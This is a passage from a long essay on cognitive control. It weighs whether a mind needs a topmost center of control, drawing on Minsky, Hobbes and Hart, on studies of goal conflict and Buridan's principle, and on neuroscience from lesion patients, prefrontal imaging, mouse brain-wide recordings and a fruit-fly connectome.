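*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) combines a study of patients with brain damage with a conceptual argument against any separate controller. It criticizes a theory meant to avoid another regress. A controller needs a signal to step in, and if that signal came from a second controller, the second would need a signal from a third, and so on. The theory instead proposes a detector that measures the conflict between rival actions and signals the controller when conflict is high.

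Cipolotti and colleagues reply that how much two actions conflict depends on how each bears on the goal, not on the distance between the movements. For example, someone typing "kilo" who hits L instead of the final O has made just as bad a mistake as if they had hit T, even though L is much closer to O on the keyboard. Working out how each action bears on the goal is the controller's job, so the detector would need the controller's results before the controller had started.

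This objection works against a detector that is supposed to measure how serious a conflict is, but less well against a crude alarm. Suppose someone has to name the ink color of the word "yellow", printed in red. A detector could multiply the strengths of the two responses, which is roughly how the best-known model measures conflict. If "red" and "yellow" are both at 0.5, the result is 0.25, and if they are at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09. The detector signals that the two responses are close in strength, without any information about which is right, and another part that stores the instruction can then strengthen attention to the ink. Such an alarm can be useful even though it would go off for ties that don't matter and, on Monday, would miss the clash between Friday's dinners.

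They also object to the word "detection", arguing that a detector must be able to miss things, whereas brain cells are directly connected and don't observe one another. This is their weakest point, because a smoke detector is in direct contact with the air and can still miss smoke.

Cipolotti and colleagues make a more interesting argument about learning. Suppose a controller chooses between two parts, each of which produces a different action. Genes can't specify enough to guide its choices in anything much more complicated than a reflex, so beyond that it has to learn, which requires some signal of success or failure. Only the final result provides that signal, so the controller has to learn from it, as every other part does. But that result depends on the controlled parts as well as on the controller. Cipolotti and colleagues define a controller as something that decides without involving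 the parts it controls. Nothing that learns in this way fits the definition, so they conclude that control belongs to the system as a whole.

Learned gating supports their premise about outcomes but not their conclusion, because a part can depend on other parts while it learns and control them afterward. The gates learn from rewards for the final response, then determine what the memory holds. Similarly, a soccer coach learns from match results that depend on the players, and still picks the team.

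Internal prediction errors also complicate the claim about outcomes. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity in a prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia circuit*, a later study of the gating model, describes a "critic" that predicts rewards and computes how far events depart from its predictions. Suppose trials earn a reward of 0.5 on average, and a 1 has come to predict 0.8. The appearance of a 1 could then produce an error signal of +0.3 before the model has pressed the right button. The critic's predictions came from earlier outcomes, so the signal isn't independent, as Cipolotti and colleagues could point out. But a controller only needs a signal that is accurate enough and arrives in time.

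The choice between built-in and learned guidance also leaves out mixtures. Genes could build the gates and make food rewarding and injury unpleasant, and experience could supply the remaining guidance.

Cipolotti and colleagues also argue that complex behavior doesn't require a controller. They point to large language models, which handle complex, extended dialogue although their design includes no separate control module and no detector of when control is needed. The paper they cite is about GPT-3, a model from 2020, and much better models since then have strengthened the point. Engineers can get complex dialogue without building in a controller, but this doesn't rule out that training produces one, because a network with a uniform design could still develop parts that regulate other parts. Cipolotti and colleagues allow for this, since they accept hierarchies in which every part learns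 from the final output.

### The theater and the boss

Dennett's best-known attack on the idea of a center is in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He thought many people who reject Descartes's soul still picture a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. He called this place the Cartesian theater. In this picture, a sight becomes conscious when it reaches the stage. But the audience would then have to see and understand the show, which starts the regress again.

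Dennett also used an illusion to argue against the theater. A red spot flashes on a screen, and a moment later a green spot flashes nearby. People report seeing one spot that moves across and turns green on the way, even though the green spot had not yet flashed when the moving spot seemed to be halfway. If there were a stage, the brain either delayed the show until the green flash arrived, or showed two separate flashes and then revised the memory. Dennett argued that neither evidence from the brain nor the person's own experience could ever decide between these. He concluded that there is no stage, and that different parts of the brain settle different details at different times, with no single moment when the result becomes conscious.

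This claim is about consciousness and leaves the question of control open, because one part of the brain could still settle every conflict without any conscious display. Dennett also denied central control. In passages that Buehler quotes, he dismissed the search for a screen in the frontal lobes where a "Boss" keeps track of projects, and he said that the brain's top is distributed. But the illusion isn't evidence for that, because it concerns when people become aware of a color, not which part of the brain prevails when aims conflict. Buehler adds that networks of simple units can have levels of processing, so treating the brain as such a network doesn't rule out a hierarchy.

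### A top made of simple parts

The regress refutes any theory that relies on a ruler with unexplained good judgment, but it doesn't refute a topmost center of control, because none of the five conditions for one requires such judgment. For example, a hypothetical child's mind could have a table that ranks every pair of aims, a mechanism that looks up any two that conflict, and a gate that can block any action. The table ranks building above wrecking until bedtime. If Wrecker's urge has a strength of 0.7 and Builder's 0.6 before then, the mechanism looks up the pair and the gate blocks Wrecker, so the tower stays up.

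The table, the lookup and the gate form a lasting unit that can settle any conflict, even in favor of the weaker side. As long as nothing else in the mind can change the table or override the gate, this unit is a topmost center of control, though no part of it understands towers. Its decisions might be poor, since a table that always ranked building first until bedtime would keep the child at the blocks through a fire alarm. Better decisions would require rankings that change with circumstances, and defenders of the unit would have to explain those rankings in equally simple terms.

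## Whether conflicts that never end show that no one is in charge

In a mind with a complete table of rankings, a conflict between two aims would last only as long as it took to look up which ranked higher. Many human conflicts last much longer. People spend years unsure whether to leave a job, and some make the same resolution every January. Minsky answered "Not necessarily" because some of our conflicts "never end and never cease to trouble us."

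### The missing steps

Minsky gives this reason in one sentence. Written out in full, the argument would go something like this:

1. If a mind had a topmost center of control, every conflict in it would go to that center.
2. The center would decide every conflict it received.
3. Its decision would end the conflict.
4. Some people have conflicts that never end.
5. So those people's minds have no topmost center, and not every mind must contain one.

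The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first three require more of a topmost center than the five conditions do. Under those conditions, any conflict can go to the center, and the other parts act on whatever it decides. But some conflicts may never reach the center, it may fail to decide the ones that do, and an overruled part may keep wanting what it wanted. So a mind could have a topmost center and still have lifelong conflicts.

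"Never end" is also imprecise. Eating and playing conflict every day, however well the child settled the matter yesterday, and a ruler that permanently chose play would starve the child. Conflicts that return because needs return are no evidence against a ruler. To support his argument, Minsky needs conflicts that stay unresolved or that continue despite a decision.

He also discusses nations that develop legal systems, corporations that set policies and individuals who turn to outside mediators before he asks what happens inside minds. When he writes of appealing to "superiors", he could mean a boss or a higher-level agent. Yet in the same passage he warns against a close analogy between a mind's smallest agents and the members of a community. So lasting disputes between people and lasting conflicts within one person need separate treatment.

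### Disputes between people

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) makes the classic case for a ruler over people. Hobbes argued that when two people disagree, there is no natural standard of right reason that both must accept. Unless they agree to stand by an arbitrator's judgment, they will come to blows or the matter will stay undecided. He concluded that peace in a society requires a sovereign who can judge every dispute and enforce the result. Nobody could have the power to judge the sovereign, because that judge would then be the real sovereign and would need a judge in turn, and so on without end.

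Hobbes also held that nobody should arbitrate their own cause. Minsky briefly considers letting one party do this in *Conflict*, the section of his book that introduces Wrecker. Wrecker wants to smash something, finds nothing in sight, and gets Builder to make a tower. The simplest policy would be to let Wrecker decide when the tower is tall enough, since Wrecker started the job. But Minsky thinks a real child's choices would depend on many other agencies as well.

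Hobbes's claim that conflicts don't end without a ruler doesn't help Minsky, though, because Minsky needs the claim that a ruler would end them. If Hobbes were right about minds as well as societies, every conflict a person settled would be evidence for a ruler in the mind.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply to theories that base law on a sovereign. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), his main target was John Austin, who held that laws are the commands of someone whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. Hart imagines a king, Rex, who dies after a long reign and leaves the throne to his son. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, so on Austin's theory the son's first order isn't law. But in a working legal system it is law immediately, because people already accept a rule about who succeeds, and the ruler's authority depends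 on that rule. In countries with a constitution that limits the legislature, there may be no person or body with unlimited legal power.

By analogy, a mind could resolve its conflicts through stable patterns of which part gives way to which, without a topmost center of control. The analogy is imperfect because Hart's officials understand the rules they apply. His account also keeps courts that give final rulings in particular cases, even though it removes the unlimited sovereign.

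Many disputes between people do last. The psychologist John Gottman and his colleagues filmed couples in a laboratory discussing a continuing disagreement, then repeated the exercise with them four years later. In *The Marriage Clinic* (1999), Gottman reports that 69% of the time, the couples were discussing what he calls a perpetual problem, one that comes from lasting differences in personality or needs. The researchers had asked for continuing disagreements, which excluded quarrels the couples had already settled, so 69% isn't the share of all marital quarrels that never end.

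In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), the political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz counted more than a thousand rivalries between countries since 1816. Only about 5% became "enduring", which required at least six militarized disputes over at least twenty years. Hobbes could explain these by the lack of a sovereign above countries, but he would find it harder to explain why most of the others faded or ended without one.

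Couples and countries have no ruler over them, so their disputes can't show whether a ruler would have ended them. To test that, we need a lasting conflict under an authority with the final say. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. Short of a constitutional amendment, no one else could overrule the court on what the Constitution required. Both rulings took effect as law, but neither ended the conflict. A final decision can settle a case without ending the dispute behind it, so the third premise is false of societies.

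It could still be true of minds. People who lose a court case remember it, resent it, and may campaign to replace the judges, but a part as simple as Wrecker might just switch off when it lost. Hobbes himself did not put a sovereign inside the individual. He described deliberation as alternating appetites and aversions that last until the person acts or gives up on the thing, and defined the will as the last appetite before the action.

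### Goals that stay in conflict

The psychologists Robert Emmons and Laura King looked for lasting conflict within individuals. In two of the studies in *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), 88 undergraduates each listed 15 things they were striving for and rated how much these conflicted. Keeping relationships equal, for example, conflicted with dominating other people. Students with more conflict reported more depression and other negative feelings, and had visited the campus health center more often over the past year. The conflict ratings were stable a year later.

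That is some evidence that conflict persists, but it is weaker than it may seem. Fifteen strivings make 105 pairs, so a student's overall rating could stay the same while conflicts between particular pairs came and went. Some people may also be quicker to describe themselves as conflicted.

In a third study, Emmons and King sampled students' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on their conflicting strivings but spent more time thinking about them. We would expect this from Minsky's theory, since an agent that loses control can keep working internally. But a topmost center of control that hadn't yet decided between the strivings would probably produce the same pattern.

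Later research supports the link between conflict and distress better than it supports any explanation of that link. A 2017 meta-analysis by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal also linked goal conflict to lower well-being, though its studies differed so much in design that they were hard to combine. In *Goal conflict, ambivalence and psychological distress*, Moberly and Dickson (2018) tested 210 undergraduates twice, a month apart. Those with more conflict between their goals had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but conflict didn't predict whether the symptoms would get worse. Perhaps distress makes people see more conflict among their goals. A month may also be too short to detect an effect.

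People can also have conflicting goals that don't trouble them. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017) reviews thirty years of this research and points out that someone may not notice a conflict until they try to pursue both goals at once. It distinguishes conflicts over limited resources, such as time and money, from inherent conflicts, in which the goals or the ways of reaching them are incompatible. Someone who wants to go to Jane's party and help Tom move on the same evening has a resource conflict, even though both would serve the goal of staying in touch with friends. A manager who tries to be friends with the staff while evaluating their performance has an inherent conflict.

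This distinction matters for Minsky's argument because a ruler in the mind can't create more time. If a woman wants to spend forty hours a week on her music and has only ten to spare, a ruler could divide those ten hours wisely, and she might still miss the other thirty for the rest of her life. Her frustration would come from her schedule, so it wouldn't be evidence about how her mind is organized. The manager's case is more relevant because the two aims conflict however much time there is.

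Gorges and Grund also describe "motivational interference", in which a rejected alternative still makes the chosen activity less enjoyable and lowers performance. A student who decides to study while friends are at the beach may stay at the desk but study less well, because the rejected goal still has an effect.

### Claims that survive a choice

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Ethical Consistency" (1965) that when two claims conflict, the one not acted on can persist even if the choice was right. He thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. A man who believes a shop is open stops believing it when he learns the shop is closed. But someone who wanted to live both by the sea and in the mountains, and chose the sea, can go on missing the mountains.

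His best-known example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Two common principles of moral reasoning make his situation look impossible:

1. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
2. He ought to get the fleet to Troy.
3. He can't do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both.
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it.

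The first, second and fourth statements imply that Agamemnon ought to do both. The fifth then implies that he can, which contradicts the third. The usual solution is to deny that the outweighed duty was a real duty. Williams rejected the fourth statement instead. It can be sensible to marry one person and sensible to marry another without being sensible to marry both, and he thought "ought" could work the same way. Both duties are then real, and Agamemnon can have reason to regret whichever one he neglects.

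Some philosophers reply that only a feeling remains, or a new duty that the right decision already takes into account. A man who misses his sister's birthday dinner because he took an injured cyclist to the hospital did what he should have done, and he still owes her an explanation. On any of these readings, someone can settle what to do and still be troubled by it. This weakens Minsky's argument, because he treats being troubled as a sign that nobody has settled the matter. Once Agamemnon's daughter is dead, no part of him can still be pushing to spare her, so the conflict is over, though he has to live with the result.

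### A contest between the eyes

Some contests in the brain continue for as long as their causes are present. If a device shows vertical stripes to a person's left eye and horizontal stripes to the right, the person usually sees mostly vertical stripes for a few seconds, then mostly horizontal ones, rather than a stable grid. The two views keep alternating for as long as the person looks. Psychologists call this binocular rivalry.

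The usual explanation is that the cells responding to each image inhibit the cells responding to the other, and the dominant group gradually weakens. Suppose the vertical group starts at a strength of 1.0 and loses 0.1 each second, while the horizontal group starts at 0.4 and gains 0.1 each second. After three seconds both are at 0.7. The horizontal group then becomes dominant and starts to weaken, so dominance keeps switching between the two.

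In 2004, the psychologists Ming Meng and Frank Tong found that people trying to hold on to one image in binocular rivalry had only weak control over which image they saw. They had considerably more control over which way they saw an ambiguous drawing of a cube. Rivalry is therefore a good counterexample to the idea of a center that can settle any conflict in the mind. Either the center doesn't decide this conflict, or its decision doesn't take effect.

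But the person can end the rivalry at once by shutting an eye. Minsky described the same kind of indirect control when he imagined a competitor to keep himself awake. This suggests that a center could have final control over what a person does without being able to choose directly which image the visual system presents. Little also depends on which stripes someone sees, so rivalry isn't much of a guide to conflicts over how to live.

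### Why even a ruler can stall

The second premise, that a center would decide every conflict it received, faces a problem unrelated to psychology. In an old story associated with the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey halfway between two equal bales of hay starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) generalized the story in *Buridan's Principle*, claiming that nothing can be guaranteed to make an either-or decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input.

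Lamport's proof places one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and starts the donkey at some position x from 0 to 1. For any given deadline, let P(x) be the donkey's position when the deadline arrives. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that P is continuous, which means that a small enough change in where the donkey starts makes only a small change in where it ends up. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must take every value in between, so P(x) = 1/2 for some starting point. From that point, and from others close to it, the donkey is still between the bales at the deadline. This is true for any deadline, including one late enough for the donkey to starve.

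Lamport and Palais (1976), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, prove a more general version for devices whose inputs change over time. They show that a device can behave continuously and that its possible inputs can form a connected set, in which any input can change gradually into any other. But the outputs that count as a decision by the deadline form separate groups, and no gradual path from "yes" to "no" stays within them. A continuous process can't turn a connected set into a disconnected one, so some inputs must leave the device undecided at the deadline.

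The proof doesn't depend on how the donkey makes up its mind, so an executive would face the same problem as a selector. A default rule, such as "go left if you can't decide," doesn't solve it. Lamport considers a driver who has to choose whether to cross the tracks ahead of a train and plans to stop if unsure. The driver then has to decide whether he is unsure, which can also take too long. Placing a second center above a stalled one doesn't guarantee a decision either, because the second has to decide whether the first has stalled.

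Random disturbances don't remove the problem either. Tiny vibrations make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose. But if the ball lands there by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Similarly, the donkey could still starve by accident, even though random disturbances make it impossible to starve it deliberately.

Long delays are rare, however. Suppose a device starts with a slight lean toward one option, the lean doubles every second, and the device decides when the lean reaches 1. With a starting lean of 1/8, it decides in 3 seconds, and with 1/1,024, it takes 10 seconds. With a starting lean of exactly 0, it never decides. If every starting lean between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the device is still undecided halves every second, falling to about one in a thousand after 10 seconds and one in a million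 after 20.

Computer designers encountered this problem in practice. When an external signal arrives at an arbitrary moment, a circuit has to decide whether it came before or after a certain point, and occasionally the circuit gets stuck at a voltage between the one that means 0 and the one that means 1. Lamport thinks some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers now give the circuit enough extra time to make such failures negligible. Psychologists were slower to take an interest. In a note on *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport recalls a paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. The paper's formula for this time went to infinity as the alternatives became equal, and the data fit the formula perfectly, but the graph showed a curve with a finite peak.

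So a topmost center couldn't guarantee a decision by Friday, and being undecided on Friday doesn't show that someone lacks one. The principle doesn't explain twenty years of indecision, though, because exact balance is rare and a small new consideration should tip it. It also doesn't favor any of the three views, since a selector can stall in the same way and a honeybee swarm can deadlock between two equal sites.

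### Conflicts that end without a ruling

Many conflicts end without a ruler's decision, so the fact that people settle conflicts is not strong evidence for a ruler. Sometimes a compromise makes a choice unnecessary. Lamport's example is someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream and has half of each. Sometimes circumstances change, as when Jane postpones her party, which leaves the evening free for helping Tom.

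Sometimes one side ends a conflict by removing what the two sides were fighting over. Minsky describes a child who has to stop playing and knocks the tower down with a sudden kick. Smashing is so quick that Wrecker can get its crash while it is briefly free from Play's control, without any part of the child having to decide that Wrecker was right. Minsky suggests that the kick may "tidy up the child's mind" while leaving a mess on the floor, because there is no longer a tower to build or wreck.

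So whether a mind's conflicts end is not a reliable sign of whether it has a topmost center of control. A mind can resolve its conflicts without such a center, or have one and still leave some conflicts unresolved.

### Leaving a conflict open on purpose

A ruler could have good reasons for not deciding. Consider a woman who wants to take a job abroad and also wants to stay near her sick father. If his doctors will have more to tell her in March, a sensible ruler would keep both plans open until then. Similarly, Lamport's driver, who is heading for a tree, may hit it if forced to choose left or right at full speed, but has as long as necessary to choose if able to stop first. People can often stop before choosing, and then indecision harms them less than a hasty choice would.

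Some conflicts may be worth keeping permanently. A doctor who feels torn between spending time with each patient and seeing everyone in the waiting room would probably become a worse doctor if she lost either aim. A topmost center of control could let the two aims compete and intervene only when one was winning too often.

A ruler could also be divided, like a committee of four that splits two against two. That would explain an occasional unresolved conflict. But if the committee tied on most questions, the other parts of the mind would have to settle them without it, and it would not actually be in charge.

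All these excuses are compatible with a topmost center, but weakness isn't, because a topmost center's decisions have to prevail. If a conflict lasts because the center made a decision and the other parts of the mind didn't follow it, that center isn't topmost, though it may still be an executive with some influence. The most useful evidence would therefore come from conflicts in which people try to stop themselves and fail.

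### When people resist and give in

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often this happens. For a week, 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, carried devices that signaled seven times a day. At each signal, they reported any desire they were having or had just had. They rated its strength from 0 to 7 and its conflict with their other goals from 0 to 4, and said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink.

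Participants reported no conflict for 53.2% of these desires, and only 8.8% conflicted strongly with another goal. The median desire had lasted between 16 and 20 minutes. Everyday conflicts like these are mostly brief, unlike the lifelong conflicts Minsky had in mind.

The participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 69.6% of the desires they didn't resist and 17.4% of those they did. So they resisted and gave in anyway roughly 570 times, or nearly three times per person in a week. Conflict seemed to affect what people did only by making them more likely to resist.

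Some of the 570 may not be real defeats for a ruler. Eating one square of chocolate counted as acting on the desire, so someone who resisted the rest of the bar was counted with someone who ate it all. People may also have changed their minds. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does what they think is worse, so someone who gives in must have judged, at that moment, that giving in was better. The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats such reversals as part of a bargain between a person's present and future selves. The participants weren't asked what they thought best when they gave in, so the study can't rule out a change of mind.

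Counting struggles could make a center of control seem weaker than it is, because the count leaves out struggles the center prevented. *Effects of trait self control on affective well being and life satisfaction* (2014) reports that people with more self-control experience less conflict, and finds some evidence that this is because they avoid it. For example, a person who never keeps cake in the house rarely has to resist eating it.

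The effect of a desire's strength is harder to explain away. Hofmann and colleagues estimated that people who resisted the weakest desires, at strength 1, gave in 10.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for desires at strength 7. If a center's decisions always prevailed, a stronger desire might persuade it more often but could never overpower it. Many people would say that a desire has overpowered them, but the percentages fit either explanation. We should expect such percentages if effort can add only a limited amount to one side, as it did for the hungry student who was trying to study.

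## What nervous systems show about where control lies

Someone who resists a piece of cake and then eats it may have changed their mind or lost a struggle, and their behavior looks the same either way. Evidence from inside the nervous system might show which happened. The three views of control also imply different findings when a brain loses a part and when researchers record its activity or trace its wiring.

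If a mind has an executive at the top, losing that part should leave the person's skills intact but remove whatever kept them in check, and the loss should show in every kind of conflict. If it has only a shared selector, losing the selector should leave an animal unable to start actions or to hold them back, as happens when the basal ganglia fail. If control has no top, damage in any one place should cause limited problems, and lines of influence should run in loops. Some observations would fit all three views. For example, a choice could show up in activity all over the brain because an executive sent out a command, because a selector released an action, or because many parts reached the choice together.

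### Patients who use whatever is in reach

The neurologist François Lhermitte (1983), in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes*, reported that some patients with frontal lobe damage felt compelled to grasp and use useful objects they saw or touched. He showed each patient an object, such as a glass, and then brought it within reach of one hand. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it, but these patients used it without asking. In *Utilization Behavior*, a review of such cases, Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014) add that the patients notice no mismatch between their actions and their intentions, and say that they wanted to do it. When doctors took one former teacher to a lecture room with a board and pens, he soon began treating them as his pupils.

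In Norman and Shallice's model, these patients have lost the supervisor, so the sight of a glass is enough to start the drinking routine. But the patients may only have been polite, since a doctor who holds out a glass seems to be asking for something. *The origins of utilization behaviour* (Shallice, Burgess and colleagues, 1989) therefore describes a patient with damage low on the inner side of both frontal lobes who was observed during other tasks. The patient still picked up and used irrelevant objects that nobody had pointed out. This happened most often in the short gaps between tasks, when no instructed schema would have been in control.

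A defender of an executive should predict something close to this, but most frontal patients don't behave this way. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, devised another test, in which the patient describes an everyday activity while the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects. In a later study that Iaccarino and colleagues describe, this test brought out the behavior in 12 of 30 frontal patients, Lhermitte's test in 3 and Shallice's in none. Damage to deep brain structures, such as the thalamus, can also cause the behavior.

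It can also be explained without a supervisor. In Goldberg's model, covered in the same review, areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes start actions from within, while areas on the outer surface start actions that the surroundings prompt. The two systems compete, so if a stroke weakens the inner one, the outer one prevails more often and the patient acts more on prompts from the surroundings.

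These patients create a dilemma for the view that every mind needs a topmost center of control, because by any ordinary standard they still have minds. If the damage removed their topmost center, then a mind can exist without one. If it removed something else, the cases aren't evidence for a topmost center. The best reply is that the damage weakened the center without destroying it. That could well be true, but then we need an independent way to tell a weakened topmost center from a strong process that only competes with others for control.

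### Layers of control in the frontal lobes

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea of ranked control. Suppose a doctor's phone buzzes. The simplest rule is to answer it. In a theater, she silences it. But tonight she is on call, so she answers it even in the theater. The right response to the phone depends on the context, and how she should treat the context depends on whether she is on call.

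In 2003, the neuroscientist Etienne Koechlin and his colleagues scanned people doing laboratory tasks with similar levels of control. Higher levels involved areas farther forward in the frontal lobes. The team estimated which areas influenced which from how their activity rose and fell together. According to *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops*, the front area influenced the middle one during the most demanding task, and the middle area influenced the one behind it when the response depended on context. The team found no directed influence during the simplest task. The paper calls this indirect evidence for a hierarchy, which is fair, because such estimates depend on which routes of influence the researchers allow in their model.

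*The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Nee and D'Esposito, 2016) found the top of the hierarchy in the middle of that region, not at the very front of the brain, where it would be natural to place it. Participants judged whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet", or whether each location followed the previous one around the points of a star. At times they also had to start a new sequence, remember their place in the old one through a series of distractions, or do both. Remembering a place for later involved the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, changing the rule involved the middle, and attending to the relevant feature involved the back. When Nee and D'Esposito modeled how these areas affected one another, the middle had the most outgoing influence relative to what it received.

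*What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?* (Badre, 2024) reviews several later results that agree. In monkeys, too, the middle region has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming connections. When researchers disrupted parts of the human frontal lobes with magnetic pulses, the effects on behavior fitted the same ranking. So the region that does the most abstract work doesn't seem to have the most influence. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes the frontmost region's role in remembering to do something in the future. On this evidence, that region seems to contribute to planning more than it directs the other regions.

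Researchers still dispute the ranking, and Duncan's single-system view does not include it. The 1-2-AX task has obvious levels, since the digit determines which letters matter. But Badre reports that one study using the task found no difference between front and back, and that others found differences in unexpected places. Some of the ranking may also depend on the basal ganglia. In a small group of people with Parkinson's disease, electrical stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus strengthened the front-to-back influence in those at an early stage.

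Even if the middle region is the top center of control in the lateral prefrontal cortex, it may not be the top center in the whole brain. These studies mostly compared it with neighboring regions, not with the hypothalamus or the brainstem, and participants sorted letters rather than resisting hunger. A region that influences others more than they influence it can also still be overruled, as a chief executive can be by a board.

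### The Stroop test and the supposed conflict detector

Imaging can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. A car's speedometer moves whenever the car speeds up, but removing it wouldn't slow the car down. Studying people who have lost the area is more informative, because if they can still do the task as well as before, the task doesn't depend on it, however active it is in everyone else.

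Besides raising the conceptual objections to conflict detection discussed earlier, Cipolotti and colleagues tested the supposed detector, the anterior cingulate cortex, in this way. This region, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is prominently active in scans of people taking the Stroop test, in which they name the ink color of a word such as "yellow" printed in red. Reading is a stronger habit than naming colors, so they have to stop themselves from reading the word aloud.

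The study included 176 patients with localized brain damage, mostly from strokes and tumors. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse than healthy people, patients with damage farther back, and patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. The researchers mapped the damage and linked poor performance to left lateral frontal areas, but found no such link for the anterior cingulate.

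The study could detect the effects of damage to the inner surface of the brain, even though strokes rarely reach it. The patients also had to think of words beginning with S, and their performance on that task did depend on the inner surface, including the anterior cingulate. This makes it less likely that the Stroop result arose only because too few patients had damage there. The researchers also compared how well different areas predicted Stroop scores, using a measure on which lower is better. The lateral areas scored 6.37, the anterior cingulate 12.16, and the two together 13.27, so adding the cingulate made the model worse.

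Strokes and tumors also tend to destroy neighboring areas together. If most people who lose area A also lose area B, B can look necessary for a task that depends only on A. Cipolotti and colleagues used a statistical method that separates the usual patterns of damage from the effects of damage on performance. Earlier studies were mostly smaller and gave mixed results. Among 15 patients whose surgeons had cut both anterior cingulates, those with larger cuts did worse on the Stroop test, but a comparison of 16 patients with cingulate damage and 15 without found no difference.

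Defenders of the detector might say that its real role is to increase effort after a difficult trial, which an overall score would reflect only weakly. Cipolotti and colleagues answer that losing the detector should lower the score whatever its exact role. This is a good answer if the detector is essential, but it doesn't rule out a detector that helps a little. Brains can also reorganize after an injury, so an area that people can do without may still have contributed before the injury.

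The study provides further evidence against a single site of control. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning were worst after damage to the right frontal lobe, whereas Stroop and word-finding scores were worst after damage to the left. If one part of the brain supervised every difficult task, we would expect damage to it to affect all three tests in much the same way. Basso, Bosio and colleagues (2025), in *Frontal Regions and Executive Function Testing*, doubt that such tests identify frontal damage at all. Their patients with damage at the front, the back or both didn't differ significantly on 25 measures of executive function. But the three groups had only 16, 6 and 6 patients, so their study would probably have missed a moderate difference.

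### Expectations across the mouse brain

Studies of patients can show which brain areas people need, but they show little about what the rest of the brain is doing at the time. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, recorded activity across almost the whole mouse brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes these recordings, which came from 139 mice in 12 laboratories and covered 279 brain areas.

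A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the middle. Correct turns earned a drop of water. For 20 to 100 trials at a time, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, and then the likely side could change without warning. On some trials the patch was invisible. A mouse could then do better than chance only by going with the side that had been more common lately, and the mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials. (A mouse that always knew the likelier side and chose it would have been right 80% of the time.)

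The task creates a small conflict when a faint patch appears on the unexpected side. An executive could settle it by combining sight and expectation just before the animal acts. In that case, we might find the expectation only in areas that make decisions. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for the expectation in the half second of activity ending just before each patch was due. They could read it from 73 of the 242 areas they analyzed, or 30.2%. About 12 would pass by chance at the usual statistical threshold. A stricter analysis, which added a second kind of recording, still left 58 areas, or 24%. These included areas that handle the first stages of vision, control movement, or lie in the frontal cortex.

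Signals about the coming movement were even more common, and Meshulam and colleagues found them almost everywhere. This doesn't show that the whole brain makes the decision, because the rest of the brain may not use what a researcher can read from an area's activity. The area may only be receiving a copy, just as every branch of a bank displays an interest rate set by a committee at head office. Findling and colleagues found that information about the expectation flowed in both directions between areas and in loops, which makes it especially hard to tell a source from a copy. Meshulam and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which researchers silenced areas that seemed to be weighing evidence, and the animals sometimes went on choosing about as well as before.

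The recordings are evidence against a strict hierarchy in which sensory areas pass signals upward and only the top area has expectations, but they are compatible with a topmost center that sends its expectations to all the other areas. To decide between such a center and a network, researchers would have to change the expectation in one area and see whether expectations in the others change too, then repeat this in many areas.

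### The wiring of a fruit fly

A wiring map can at least show which parts of a nervous system could influence which others. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps about 160,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one adult fruit fly. The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Earlier maps of the brain and the cord came from different flies, so researchers could rarely follow a pathway from one into the other.

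To find out which neurons might control which others, the team calculated the influence of every neuron on every other. They modeled a steady signal in one neuron and computed how much of it reaches the rest, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's input. Suppose neuron A supplies 30 of neuron B's 100 input connections, and B supplies 20 of neuron C's 100. In a simplified version of the calculation, a signal of 1 in A produces 0.3 in B and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in C. If C also supplies 10 of B's connections, a little of the signal returns to B, which settles at about 0.306. The published score is a logarithm of this result plus a constant, so it falls by roughly the same amount with each extra step between two neurons.

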